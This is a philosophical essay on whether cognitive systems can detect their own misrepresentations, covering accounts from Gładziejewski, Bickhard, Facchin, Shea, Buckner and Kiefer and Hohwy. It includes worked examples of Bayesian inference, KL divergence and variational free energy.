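A mistake that never causes harm is harder to deal with. Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's, but they can't sting. Suppose someone takes every hoverfly for a wasp and backs away from it. She predicts that nothing will sting her if she keeps her distance, and nothing does. Her hypothesis is false every time, but the actions it leads to keep prediction error low throughout her life. The definition implies that she has not misrepresented the hoverflies, which seems wrong.

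Gładziejewski could answer that her hypothesis would produce a large error if she closed her hand around the insect and waited for the sting. But the definition is about what the hypothesis leads her to do, and this hypothesis leads her to back away. He could also say that hoverflies fly differently from wasps, so she would make prediction errors if she watched for long enough. That may be true, but she is wrong about the insect however briefly she looks at it.

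Another option is to accept the result and say that her hypothesis means only *striped insect of a certain size*, which is true of hoverflies. This would bring back a version of the disjunction problem.

The 2015 version has a similar difficulty. If a groove's content is the track on which it would guide the car successfully, a slightly crooked groove on a wide track is not in error, because the car gets through. But the distance sensors would register a mismatch and might stop the car. The car would then have detected an "error" that the definition doesn't count as one.

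The simplest repair would be to count a hypothesis as false whenever it does not correspond to the cause of the input. Failed action would then determine which errors the system has a chance to detect. The woman who avoids hoverflies would be mistaken even though she has no occasion to discover it, much as Alice was wrong about her bus before she had any evidence.

With this repair, Gładziejewski still requires more than correspondence between the model and the world. The model must also guide action, and success must depend on the model's resemblance to the world. He can keep this general connection between accuracy and success without requiring every type of error to lead to failure.

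### Facchin's robot and smoke detector

Facchin denies that generative models are structural representations, but in the paper with the coffee example he says that they "clearly satisfy" the error-detection condition. He objects there to the argument for structural resemblance, because it treats the model as a graph, which is a mathematical object, whereas a representation in the brain has to be a physical thing that resembles its target. If he is right, there may be plenty of prediction error in the brain, but nobody has yet shown that it is a sign of failed resemblance.

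In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), Facchin makes a different point about the error-detection condition. The challenge comes from Ramsey, who asks anyone who calls a part of a system a representation to show what it does that makes it one. Facchin rejects the suggestion that error detection is dispensable, because the condition suits predictive processing and helps to exclude trivial cases. But he argues that it doesn't exclude enough of them. On his view, some receptors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. Receptors are parts whose states reliably correlate with something outside the system and trigger a response, and Ramsey thinks they merely pass causes along, as a gun's firing pin does.

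Facchin's example of error detection is Bovet's robot controller, which has a separate small network for each of the robot's senses and for its motors. In each network, one group of units registers the current state, and a second takes on the state one would expect given the activity in the other networks. For example, when the robot moves forward, the second group in the visual network takes on the state that goes with an expanding scene. A third group responds to the difference between the first two and passes that difference to the other networks. These differences drive the motors, so the robot moves only if at least one network is producing an error.

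In experiments with a T-shaped maze, the robot learned to find a reward by turning towards the side where it had felt a touch. To do this, it came to rely more on the connection between touch and movement than on that between vision and movement. Facchin takes this to show that the robot can implicitly assess which errors matter. The robot closely fits the predict-and-compare design.

One could conclude from this that the robot has representations. To resist that conclusion, Facchin imagines a smoke detector on a ceiling, in a place where fires also produce heavy fumes that stay near the floor. The detector can't sense these fumes, so its designers add a capacitor that stores energy while the detector registers a fire and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and also leaves more energy stored in the capacitor.

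The device also has a timer, which turns the alarm off after a set period unless a metal strip has registered a rise in temperature. The device can therefore correct a false alarm, because if there was no heat, there was probably no fire, and so no fumes. Facchin thinks the capacitor nevertheless works simply as a battery, and that calling it a representation adds nothing to our understanding of the device.

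The smoke detector seems a weaker example of error detection than the robot. The strip responds to heat, which is separate evidence of a fire. It does not check whether ringing the alarm has achieved anything, and the capacitor does not generate a prediction for the timer to compare with the input. This is like checking a map by asking a passer-by, whereas Gładziejewski's account is about discovering that the map is wrong by getting lost. But Facchin could reply that Gładziejewski accepts any reliable indicator that makes a mechanism react to its false representations. The strip is hard to exclude by that standard.

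Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would exclude receptors on other grounds, because receptors don't exploit a resemblance. Facchin disputes this too. A thermostat's strip has to change state in the same order as the temperature changes, or the furnace will switch at the wrong times. He counts this matching order as a resemblance that the thermostat exploits.

Facchin's argument also depends on how one reads the condition. Taken literally, the condition requires a system to detect the *representational* errors of one of its parts. A capacitor that represents nothing has no such errors, so it would fail. But we would then have to know whether something was a representation before we could apply the condition, so the condition could not help Gładziejewski answer Ramsey's challenge.

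The condition helps only if it describes the mechanism in neutral terms, for example as registering a difference between expected and received signals and changing its behaviour in response. Bovet's robot does both. If Facchin is right that the robot has no representations, a system can register and correct mismatches without representing anything. Prediction error could still reveal misrepresentation in a brain, but only if something other than the error signal gives the brain's states their content.

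## What more may be needed before a system detects its own error

A thermostat registers a mismatch and corrects it, but it doesn't seem to detect that it was wrong about anything. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C when the room is at 17 °C. Its metal strip bends to the curve that goes with 17 °C, the furnace comes on and the room warms up. The setting and the room temperature differed, but if the strip represents temperature at all, it did so correctly throughout.

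If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip can bend to its curve for 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays at 17. The strip is then wrong about the room by three degrees, but it matches the setting, so the furnace stays off. The thermostat can therefore register no mismatch when its strip is wrong, just as it can register one when the strip is accurate. It responds to every mismatch by changing the room, and it has no part that could respond to a fault in the strip.

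Some prediction errors in a brain would be like the thermostat's mismatch. Someone reaching for a light switch in the dark has a prediction error until their finger touches it, but may be right all along about where the switch is. Detecting a false representation seems to require something besides an error signal, and philosophers disagree about what.

### Bickhard's argument for detectable error

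Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, requires that a representation be capable of being wrong in a way that the system using it can detect. He begins with how an organism could do this without comparing its representations with the world:

1. An action presupposes something about the environment.
2. What it presupposes can be false.
3. If the action fails, at least one of its presuppositions was false.
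4. The system can detect that its action has failed.

The fourth step would be circular if the organism had to represent the expected result, since Bickhard is trying to explain representation. He avoids this by making the expected result a state of the organism itself. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue, but if it also sees a hawk's shadow, it can jump into the water. Something in the frog has to indicate which actions are available and what each should lead to. Bickhard suggests pointers, like those in a computer program. One points to the routine for the action, and another to the internal state the frog should then enter. If the frog flicks its tongue and doesn't enter that state, the indication was wrong. This failure can affect what the frog does next without the frog representing anything.

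For the frog's tongue-flick to succeed, the environment must have certain properties. These are the truth conditions of the indication, but the frog does not represent them explicitly. Bickhard concludes that the frog represents an opportunity for tongue-flicking and eating, not a fly. He thinks representations of objects develop from networks of such indications. For a child, a toy block is something to look at, throw, drop or chew. Each possibility indicates the others, and they all remain if she puts the block in a toy box, but not if the block burns.

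To connect detection with representation, Bickhard then argues that only what can be in error for the system can be "not in error" for the system, and only what can be "not in error" for the system can represent anything for it. He supports this with an argument about learning. An organism can use an error to guide its behaviour only if it can detect the error, so without detection, anything it appeared to learn would have to be built in beforehand. Sceptics argue that nobody can detect representational error, because we can only check representations against other representations. Bickhard replies that if they were right, neither animals nor machines could learn to represent anything.

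This argument shows that an organism that learns new representations from experience must be able to register some of its failures, but not that every representation has to be open to such a check, or that a creature that can't learn has no representations.

The phrase "for the system" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an error matters to the system itself, and not just to an observer, or that the system can detect the error. A frog that filled its stomach with pellets would starve even if it couldn't tell them from flies. Bickhard wants representation that doesn't depend on an observer, but that seems to require only that errors matter to the system.

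### Theories that require only the possibility of error

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who base content on function, require that a state can be false but not that its owner can find out that it is. Bickhard objects that to detect its own error, a frog would have to compare its present state with its evolutionary history, about which it knows nothing.

Bickhard makes a similar objection to asymmetric dependence, Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem. On Fodor's proposal, a "cow" state still means *cow* even if a horse sometimes triggers it on a dark night. This is because horses wouldn't trigger the state unless cows did, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard argues that only an outside observer could check this. He also gives a counterexample in which a poison molecule triggers a cell's receptor by mimicking a transmitter molecule. The poison can do this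 only because the transmitter can, and the dependence doesn't run the other way, but the cell's activity doesn't represent either molecule.

The counterexample is a good reason to doubt that asymmetric dependence is enough for representation. The objection about access is weaker, because detecting an error requires a reliable sign of falsehood rather than access to the facts that make the state false. A banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it, but a shopkeeper can detect a counterfeit by the feel of the paper without knowing who that was. Similarly, a frog's state could be false because of its evolutionary function, and the frog could detect the error by taste.

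Bickhard relies on such signs too. A frog that doesn't enter the expected state has some evidence that there was no meal in front of it, but a cramp in its tongue could also have kept it from entering that state. He could answer that the indication was wrong in either case, because being wrong just means that the frog doesn't enter the state. That is true of the frog's expectation about itself, but the frog still has only indirect evidence about the environment, as it would on Dretske's theory.

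Errors that nobody detects can also explain behaviour. Shea gives the example of delusions, which disrupt patients' lives partly because the patients radically misrepresent the world. This explanation works whether or not the patients can discover their mistake.

Bielecka (2019), in *I Err, Therefore I Think*, agrees with Bickhard that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan explain at most how error is possible, not how a system detects it. But she keeps the function-based framework and adds an account of detection. Piekarski (2020), in *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego*, thinks this framework still has trouble with the role of the observer, but he defends her account and suggests supplementing it with the constraints that an environment places on a mechanism.

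### Checking one source against another

Bielecka adds that a system has access to whether its representations are adequate as long as it can detect inconsistencies in its information.

Bielecka and Miłkowski contrast this with simple negative feedback, using the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The position of the balls carries information about the engine's speed, but the governor can't respond to whether that information is accurate. If its arms stick, the engine may run too fast and the governor won't correct it. A more advanced controller could compare two or more independent indicators of speed and adjust the engine if necessary.

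A thermostat could be improved in the same way. If a second thermometer across the room reads 17 while the strip above the lamp reads 20, at least one of them is giving the wrong temperature for the room. If a third thermometer also reads 17, the thermostat could go by the majority and turn on the furnace.

For Bielecka and Miłkowski, whether a circuit comparing two voltages is any more sensitive to content than a governor depends on what happens after the comparison. Some further mechanism must respond to whether the representation is accurate, not just to the physical properties of its vehicle. The improved thermostat meets this condition if its thermometers disagree mainly when one of them is wrong, and if the disagreement changes which one controls the furnace. This is a modest kind of sensitivity to content, and Facchin's smoke detector, which uses a separate heat sensor to correct false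 alarms, might have it too.

The check works only if the sources tend to go wrong separately. Suppose each of three thermometers is wrong on 10% of days. If their faults are independent, two or more will be wrong on only 2.8% of days, so the majority reading will be wrong at most that often. If all three hang above the same radiator, they may all be wrong on the same 10% of days, and on those days they will agree.

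Fodor's contrast between Macbeth, who can recover from his mistake, and the frog, which can't, fits this proposal well. In Shakespeare's play, Macbeth reaches for the dagger and closes his hand on nothing. His action fails, as Bickhard's account requires, but the failure is informative because touch contradicts sight. He decides that the dagger is a product of his mind but goes on seeing it, so a person can detect a misrepresentation without getting rid of it. For the frog to recover similarly, its mouth or stomach would have to react differently to pellets than to flies, and that difference would have to affect how it treated the next pellet.

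### When coherence produces errors

Gładziejewski (2020), in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy*, gives coherence a larger role than Bielecka does. He explores the idea that cognitive systems acquire and give up representations to make them fit together. This strategy makes sense if coherence tends to increase the proportion of true representations. But he also considers apparent counterexamples from perception, motor control, episodic memory and cognitive dissonance, where maximising coherence seems to systematically produce misrepresentations.

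Familiar examples show how this could happen. When a film shows someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many people hear "da", a compromise between the two. On some predictive accounts of movement, the brain starts to move an arm by predicting the sensations of a moving arm and giving little weight to evidence that the arm is still. Someone remembering a professor's office may recall books that weren't there, because such offices usually have books. Someone who paid too much for a car may come to think the car is better than it is.

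Gładziejewski replies that such cases are only apparent counterexamples, because the claim is that coherence guides a system to the truth *all else being equal*. This seems right about speech and memory. A voice and a pair of moving lips normally belong to the same speaker, so combining them usually makes hearing more accurate. Most professors' offices also contain books, so filling them in is a good guess. A generally reliable method can still make the same mistake every time in unusual conditions. The false prediction about the arm soon becomes true, because the arm moves.

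The car is a harder case. The buyer's new opinion fits his decision to buy, but the decision is no evidence about the engine, so the extra coherence doesn't make his opinion more likely to be true. One could say that all else is not equal here, since the buyer also wants to think well of himself. That is plausible, but it limits the claim, because coherence would then be a guide to truth only when the things that fit together carry separate information, as the thermometers do.

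The buyer's case is also a problem for Bielecka's account of detection. The buyer's error came from seeking coherence between his opinion of the car and his decision. Once he has talked himself into liking the car, the two no longer conflict, so checking them for consistency doesn't reveal the error.

### Signals about the system's own estimates

Shea (2012) claims in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that some error signals in the brain represent other representations. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain produce a signal when a reward is larger or smaller than expected, and this signal affects later choices. Shea reports that humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps even insects have such signals.

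Suppose a rat expects four drops of juice for pressing a lever and gets six. The reward prediction error is 2, and if the rat corrects its estimate by a quarter of each error, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.5. Unlike the thermostat's mismatch, which changes the room, this error changes the estimate. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that, on Shea's view, the error signal indicates that the estimate is inaccurate.

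If Shea is right, representing one's own representations is much more common than many researchers think. They often regard it as a sophisticated achievement, and whether animals other than dolphins and some primates do it is controversial. Shea also claims more than Gładziejewski, who requires only a detector that makes the system react to its false representations.

But one could also read the signal as being about the juice, indicating that there was more than usual. The rat's brain uses the signal to revise an estimate, which gives some support to Shea's reading, but this may show only what the signal does rather than what it represents.

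Chance also makes the signal hard to interpret. Suppose the lever gives two drops half the time and six drops the other half. An estimate of four is exactly right as an average, yet the error is 2 or −2 after every press. If the signal means that the estimate is inaccurate, it is false every time. It may instead mean something weaker, such as that this reward differed from the estimate.

It is unclear how far Shea's account extends to predictive processing. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes the dopamine system as having a single estimate of the reward for a given behaviour and no model of what causes what. A generative model contains many hypotheses and probabilities, any of which might be responsible for an error, so it is harder to say which one the error signal is about. Researchers have also found signals in the brain that correspond to reward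 prediction errors, but it isn't settled whether the brain contains a hierarchy of generative models.

### Using error correction to settle content

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, uses error correction to determine what a representation is about. He thinks Dretske's theory, which looks back to how a state acquired its function, faces a dilemma. If the state must have correlated perfectly with its content during learning, then learners can't make mistakes while they learn, but they plainly do. If a looser correlation is enough, a state that guides a bird's feeding may have correlated with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, so it is hard to say which it represents.

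Buckner instead gives a forward-looking account, in which a representation's content is whatever a predictive learning system reliably tends to bring the representation into better informational contact with over time, in response to prediction error.

He mentions that a concept of apples can be about apples even if its owner sometimes applies it to wax fruit. Imagine a child who sees 80 apples and 20 wax ones, and whose "apple" state occurs for all 100, so that only 80% of its occurrences go with real apples. Then she bites into some wax, gets an unexpected taste, and starts attending to weight and smell. When she next sees the same objects, the state occurs for all 80 apples and only 2 of the wax ones, so nearly 98% of its occurrences go with apples. Learning has made the state a better detector of apples but a worse detector of things that are *apples or wax apples*, because it now misses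 18 of those. This is a reason to say that its responses to wax apples were mistakes.

The theory is less helpful when someone never receives the relevant feedback. The woman who takes hoverflies for wasps and always backs away gets no error that would lead her to tell them apart. Her actual learning may never make the state track wasps more accurately, so to count her as mistaken, Buckner would have to appeal to what she would learn if she stayed for a closer look.

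Buckner doesn't require this kind of correction for all content. He suggests that natural selection may produce one basic kind of content and simple associative learning another, while prediction-error learning supports a more flexible kind. For animals that learn very inflexibly, such as frogs, he thinks modest contents tied to how things look are the more promising choice.

### Condition, evidence or further ability

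Bickhard holds that a system must be able to detect its own errors to have any representations. Gładziejewski argues in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too* that this ability can't be what makes something a representation, because a system without representations can detect only that an action has failed.

Gładziejewski imagines two robots that move without using representations and get feedback about failure. Robot A uses the feedback to correct a movement while making it, and robot B uses it to change the connections in its network, so that it moves differently in future. He sees no reason why correcting later should turn B into a system with representations. His own four-part account of representation includes error detection, but it also requires a resemblance that guides action, and that resemblance could supply the representation whose errors the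 system detects.

Bielecka and Miłkowski treat detection mainly as evidence. If a system can find and correct its mistakes, we have a reason to attribute contents to it, and its corrections help show what those contents are. But they also say that learning from mistakes requires at least rudimentary representation, and robot B looks like a counterexample. They could answer that B responds to failure without checking whether anything in it is accurate, which would make it more like a governor than Macbeth. They make a similar point about machine learning, that computing the difference between expected and actual values doesn't by itself make a network's data structures representational.

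Dretske and Millikan can treat error detection as a further ability that only some creatures with representations have. This fits well with treating detection as evidence of content, since an ability can reveal content without creating it. Bickhard's argument then applies to learners, who need the ability.

The standards give different results for the thermostat, the frog and a brain that works as predictive processing describes.

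| What the standard requires | Ordinary thermostat | Frog snapping at a pellet | Predictive brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dretske and Millikan: a state that can be false | only by its designers' standard | yes | yes, if its states have the right functions |
| Bickhard: detecting that an indicated action has failed | no | depends on the outcome it indicates | yes |
| Bielecka and Miłkowski: checking accuracy against several sources | no | no, if Fodor is right | yes, where it has separate sources |
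| Shea: a signal about the system's own estimate | no | only if it learns what reward to expect | yes, for expected reward |
| Buckner: learning that improves contact with the content | no | probably not for pellets | yes, if it keeps learning |

The thermostat fails Bickhard's test because it has no expectation about what turning on the furnace will do. If the furnace breaks, the strip stays cold and the thermostat keeps signaling for heat.

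The frog is harder to classify, even on Bickhard's own view. If the flick is supposed to lead to a full mouth, a pellet is enough, and the frog has made no error. If it is supposed to lead to a state that only digestible food produces, the pellet falsifies the indication, though the frog may register this too late to avoid the next pellet. Gładziejewski thinks the frog's snapping is a reflex that involves no representation. He also describes a frog after surgery to remove one side of its optic tectum, the part of the brain that responds to flies. The nerve from the eye eventually grows into the remaining side, and the frog snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. If frogs could use their misses to correct themselves, we would expect this frog to learn to aim at the other side.

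A predictive brain only partly meets Bielecka and Miłkowski's standard. It compares an input with a prediction from a model that earlier inputs from the same sense may have shaped, so a fault in that sense can affect both the input and the prediction. This is why touch gave Macbeth a better check on his eyes than a second look would have.

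## Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure of error

On Gładziejewski's account, the person who tries to hug a tiger discovers the mistake because the action goes wrong. Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy look for a sign of error that doesn't depend on action. In *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, they compare a system's actual estimate of what is causing its input with the estimate it would reach if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly to its own generative model. They propose that the system misrepresents whenever the two differ.

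A system that always reasoned perfectly from its model would never misrepresent in this sense. The proposal therefore matters only if brains have to approximate such reasoning.

### Why a brain would have to approximate

Kiefer and Hohwy use the example of a dog that may be in its pen or out for a walk. Suppose a neighbour hears a bark. Her model gives the pen a prior probability of 0.7 and the walk 0.3. The dog barks more on walks, so the model gives this bark a probability of 0.2 if the dog is in the pen and 0.6 if it is on a walk. (All these numbers are made up.) Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives the joint probability p(e,h) of the evidence e, which is the bark, and each hypothesis h:

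pen: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

walk: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

These joint probabilities add up to 0.32, which is p(e), the model's probability of hearing such a bark. Dividing each by this total gives 0.4375 for the pen and 0.5625 for the walk. This is the true posterior, p(h|e), but it is "true" only in the sense that it follows from the neighbour's model. The dog may be in its pen even though the walk is more probable.

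The total is easy to work out for two hypotheses. But a realistic model of a street has to allow for every combination of the dog, its owner, the traffic, the wind and much else. Thirty causes that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. Some models have a structure that simplifies the sum, but many don't. According to Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, the problem usually arises when the causes vary continuously, as the dog's distance does. The sum then becomes an integral over infinitely many possibilities, which may be impossible to compute in practice.

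The alternative is to start with a rough estimate and improve it. This estimate is the recognition distribution, q(h), which gives a probability to each hypothesis. The system considers only distributions that are simple enough to handle and looks for the one closest to the true posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. Suppose the neighbour starts by giving a probability of 0.8 to the pen and 0.2 to the walk.

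### KL divergence and free energy

To say how close q(h) is to the posterior, we need a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h|e)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the neighbour's estimate, using natural logarithms, it is

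0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4375) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5625) = 0.276.

The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give, as logarithms to base 2 give bits.

The measure is asymmetric because it weights each logarithm by the first distribution. Swapping q and p in the example gives 0.318 instead of 0.276. The difference can be much larger. If the neighbour were certain that the dog was in its pen, the divergence would be 0.827 nats in the first direction and infinite in the other, because she would have ruled out the dog being elsewhere, which the posterior makes more likely than not. Variational inference uses the first direction partly because the weights then come from q(h), which the system has, rather than from the posterior, which it lacks.

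But the posterior still appears inside the logarithm. To avoid it, we can use the fact that p(h|e) = p(e,h) / p(e). Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) = log p(e) + Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(e,h)].

The term log p(e) comes out of the sum because it is the same for every hypothesis and the probabilities in q(h) add up to 1. If we write L for Σ q(h) log [p(e,h) / q(h)], which is the last term with its sign reversed, we can rearrange this as

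log p(e) = KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) + L.

In the example, L is 0.8 × ln(0.14 / 0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.18 / 0.2), or −1.415. Adding the divergence of 0.276 gives −1.139, which is the natural logarithm of 0.32.

The advantage of L is that it requires only q(h) and the joint probabilities. The sum still runs over every hypothesis, but a simple enough q(h) can keep it manageable. Variational free energy, F, is −L, so it is 1.415 here. The negative logarithm of p(e) is the surprise of the evidence, a technical term for how improbable the evidence is under the model. The identity then says that free energy is the divergence plus the surprise:

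F = KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) − log p(e).

Mann and colleagues also explain free energy as the sum of two penalties, one for moving far from the prior and one for favouring hypotheses that make the evidence improbable. The neighbour's estimate of 0.8 is close to her prior of 0.7, so the first penalty is only about 0.03. But the pen explains the bark badly, so the second is 1.39. If she moved to the true posterior, the first penalty would rise to 0.15 and the second would fall to 0.99, giving the lowest possible sum.

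Here are the results for four estimates of where the dog is, given the same bark.

| Estimate (pen, walk) | Divergence from posterior | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.276 | 1.415 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.053 | 1.193 |
| 0.4375, 0.5625 | 0 | 1.139 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.275 | 1.415 |

The two columns always differ by 1.139, the surprise of the bark. A system that lowers its free energy while the evidence stays the same therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. Predictive processing is supposed to be one way of doing this, because reducing precision-weighted prediction error reduces free energy if the distributions involved follow bell curves.

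### What the divergence is supposed to show

Kiefer and Hohwy count the inferred state of the world as a misrepresentation whenever KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) is greater than zero. In their illustration, the walk is the most probable explanation of the input under q(h), but the pen is the most probable under the true posterior. The neighbour makes the opposite mistake, favouring the pen although the walk is the most probable explanation under her own model.

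But the measure doesn't depend on which hypothesis is judged most probable. Someone who gave the walk a probability of 0.9 would agree with the posterior that a walk was likely, but her divergence would still be 0.275, almost the same as the neighbour's, because she would be much too confident. It seems reasonable to call this an error. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain on evidence that supports 56% misstates the chances even if it rains. Nearly every approximate inference then misrepresents to some degree, so the size of the divergence matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

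Kiefer and Hohwy first consider a simpler measure, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983. It also uses a KL divergence, and it compares the sensory inputs that a network's model generates with those the environment produces. Kiefer and Hohwy object that it ignores the structure of the model, because two networks with very different hidden causes could, in principle, generate the same inputs. They prefer a measure that depends on the probabilities of the hypotheses, because the dependencies among hypotheses make up the structure that is supposed to resemble the world.

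In 1999, Hinton and Sejnowski gave a less demanding interpretation of the measure that Kiefer and Hohwy adopted, describing it as showing how difficult it is to perform inference with a model. A system with a complicated but accurate model might have a large divergence because it had too little time or computing power for inference. For Kiefer and Hohwy, this would still be misrepresentation, but only relative to the system's own model.

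The internal measure of error compares one part of a system with another. In the networks Kiefer and Hohwy describe, bottom-up connections from input to hypotheses implement the recognition model, and top-down connections from hypotheses to predicted input implement the generative model. The two models can disagree only if they represent the same things, which their different structures might seem to rule out. Kiefer and Hohwy answer that in a well-trained system the recognition model is approximately the inverse of the generative model, so the two share a structure, roughly as a face and its mirror image do.

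Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, object that the KL divergence measures only information and has nothing to do with content. They are responding to the argument that predictive processing must involve representation because the divergence provides an accessible measure of misrepresentation. They argue that the divergence can be shown in a few steps to amount to covariance, and that two things can vary together without either representing the other.

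They are right that a positive divergence alone doesn't make anything a misrepresentation. We could calculate the KL divergence between the distributions of eye colour in two towns, but neither distribution would misrepresent the other. However, Kiefer and Hohwy don't need the divergence to supply content, because they hold that a state gets its content from its role in a model that resembles the world. They say explicitly that both kinds of error they discuss require states that already have content, just as two people can contradict each other only if each says something. So the objection shows that we can't infer content from a divergence, but it leaves open whether the divergence can measure error in a system that has content for some other reason.

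If q(h) and the posterior differ, we also need a reason to treat q(h) as the one in error. *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle* (Hohwy 2021) distinguishes what a system would infer, given its causal dispositions, from what it should infer, given the content of its model. Hohwy thinks a theory that removes this distinction can't explain representation, because the system could no longer apply its model incorrectly. The disjunction problem threatens the distinction, and minimising free energy is supposed to restore it by making approximate Bayesian inference the standard for the system. By that standard, the neighbour should give the walk a probability of 0.5625, but she gives it 0.2.

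This works only if something other than her conclusions determines what her model is. Suppose we knew only that she started with 0.7 for the pen, heard the bark and ended with 0.8. Her 0.8 would be a mistake if her model gave the bark a likelihood of 0.2 in the pen and 0.6 on a walk, but exactly right if the likelihoods were 0.6 and 0.35. Hohwy mentions a general result of this kind from decision theory, the complete class theorem. He takes it to mean that we can describe any system's behaviour as optimal given some set of prior beliefs.

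Kiefer and Hohwy can answer this because they treat the generative model as a separate part of the brain. If we could activate the "pen" hypothesis and record what the top-down connections then predict, our evidence about the likelihoods wouldn't depend on what the neighbour concludes from a bark. But Mann and colleagues point out that some researchers use generative models only to describe how an agent behaves, without claiming that the agent contains one. On that view, it is hard to see what would make the neighbour's conclusion a mistake rather than the correct result of a different model.

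In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) name Kiefer and Hohwy's view among their targets. They argue that, in the broader theory of active inference, generative and recognition models serve to select actions and are not structural representations. If they are right, a large divergence could still lead to poor choices, but we would need a further argument to call it misrepresentation.

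### Whether a system could find its own divergence

The main attraction of the internal measure is that a system is supposed to be able to use it. No system can check its model directly against the world, but Kiefer and Hohwy say that the internal measure is accessible from the "animal's perspective" (a phrase from the philosopher Chris Eliasmith) and that learning can therefore use it.

The neighbour would need the true posterior to calculate the divergence directly, but she uses q(h) because that posterior is too hard to compute. If she could compute it, she could adopt it and would have no error left to measure. This difficulty is easy to miss in the example because there are only two hypotheses, so anyone can work out the posterior by hand. Mann and colleagues give a similar warning about their own example, in which someone hears a cat and has to infer which of two rooms it is in. They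 plot free energy for every possible estimate, but note that an agent wouldn't usually have the information needed to do this.

The system can evaluate free energy, but this is the sum of the divergence and the surprise of the evidence. Suppose that on another evening the neighbour hears a whimper, which her model gives a probability of 0.27 if the dog is in the pen and 0.18 if it is on a walk. The joint probabilities are 0.189 and 0.054, so the probability of a whimper is 0.243. The posterior is 0.778 for the pen and 0.222 for the walk. If she infers these posterior probabilities, her divergence is zero and her free energy is −ln 0.243, or 1.415.

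This is also her free energy after the bark, when she gave the pen 0.8 and the walk 0.2, and her estimates on the two evenings are nearly the same. She therefore cannot tell from her estimate or its free energy whether she reasoned perfectly about a somewhat unusual sound, as she did on one evening, or badly about a more common one, as she did on the other.

In his later paper, Hohwy acknowledges that a system can't evaluate the posterior directly but says that it can evaluate the divergence. His reason is that the divergence plus the surprise equals free energy, which the system can minimise. This supports the claim that the system can evaluate the total, but not the claim that it can evaluate each part.

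The claim is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same paper. Hohwy begins from a remark by Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the free energy principle, that a system "cannot know whether its sensations are surprising". Hohwy explains that to find out, the system would have to average over an infinite number of copies of itself in all possible states. But if the neighbour knew her free energy of 1.415 and her divergence of 0.276, she could subtract the divergence from the free energy to get 1.139, the surprise of the bark. A system that can evaluate its free energy can therefore work out its divergence only if it can also work out the surprise.

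A system might try to estimate the surprise of an input by running its model many times and counting how often the model produced that input. This could work for a bark, if the model treated all barks alike. It would not work for a detailed visual scene, because the model could run for a lifetime without producing exactly the same scene twice. Better methods exist, but they take more computation, and the system would need some reason to trust the result.

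### What a system can find out from free energy

Free energy can still help detect errors despite this objection. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the approximating distribution, q(h), doesn't appear in the surprise term. So as long as the evidence stays the same, changing q(h) can change free energy only by changing the divergence. Hohwy relies on this when he says that if free energy falls while the sensations are fixed, q(h) must come closer to the posterior.

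Suppose the neighbour thinks about the bark for longer and revises her estimate from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. Her free energy falls from 1.415 to 1.193, a drop of about 0.22. She can't tell that her remaining divergence is 0.053, but a divergence can't be negative, so her earlier estimate must have been wrong by at least 0.22 nats. She has found out that she misrepresented the situation, relative to her own model, and she now has a better estimate.

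This would be a real case of system-detectable error, but the system can detect the error only after it has found a better estimate. If it finds none, it cannot tell from its free energy that one exists.

To learn of its earlier error, the system also has to keep some record of its previous free energy. It could improve its estimate without this record, because a network can follow local prediction errors towards a lower free energy, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl without measuring its height. Whether such a network detects its errors depends on what counts as detection. Gładziejewski requires only that something in the system reliably make it react when it is wrong, and the local prediction errors might do that. If detection requires a system to register that it was wrong, or how wrong it was, then following local prediction errors is not enough.

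A system can tell which changes reduce its error without knowing how large the error is. This is probably enough for learning, so Kiefer and Hohwy can keep the claim that the system can exploit the internal measure, but they should give up the stronger claim that it has access to the measure itself.

Sensory input rarely stays the same for long, and comparisons of free energy across different inputs are much less informative. Suppose the neighbour infers the exact posterior after the bark, so that her free energy is 1.139 and her divergence is zero. On another evening, with the same priors, she hears nothing. In her model, silence has a probability of 0.53 if the dog is in the pen and 0.22 if it is on a walk, which makes the posterior for the pen about 0.85. If she gives the pen only 0.6, her inference is worse than it was after the bark, with a divergence of 0.18, but her free energy is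 lower, at 1.01, because silence is more common than barking.

A system could reduce this problem by holding one piece of evidence fixed while it tried several estimates. It could also average over many occasions. If the average surprise of its inputs stayed about the same, a lasting fall in average free energy would mean that its inferences had improved. But the system would have to assume that its surroundings had not become more predictable, as a street does at night.

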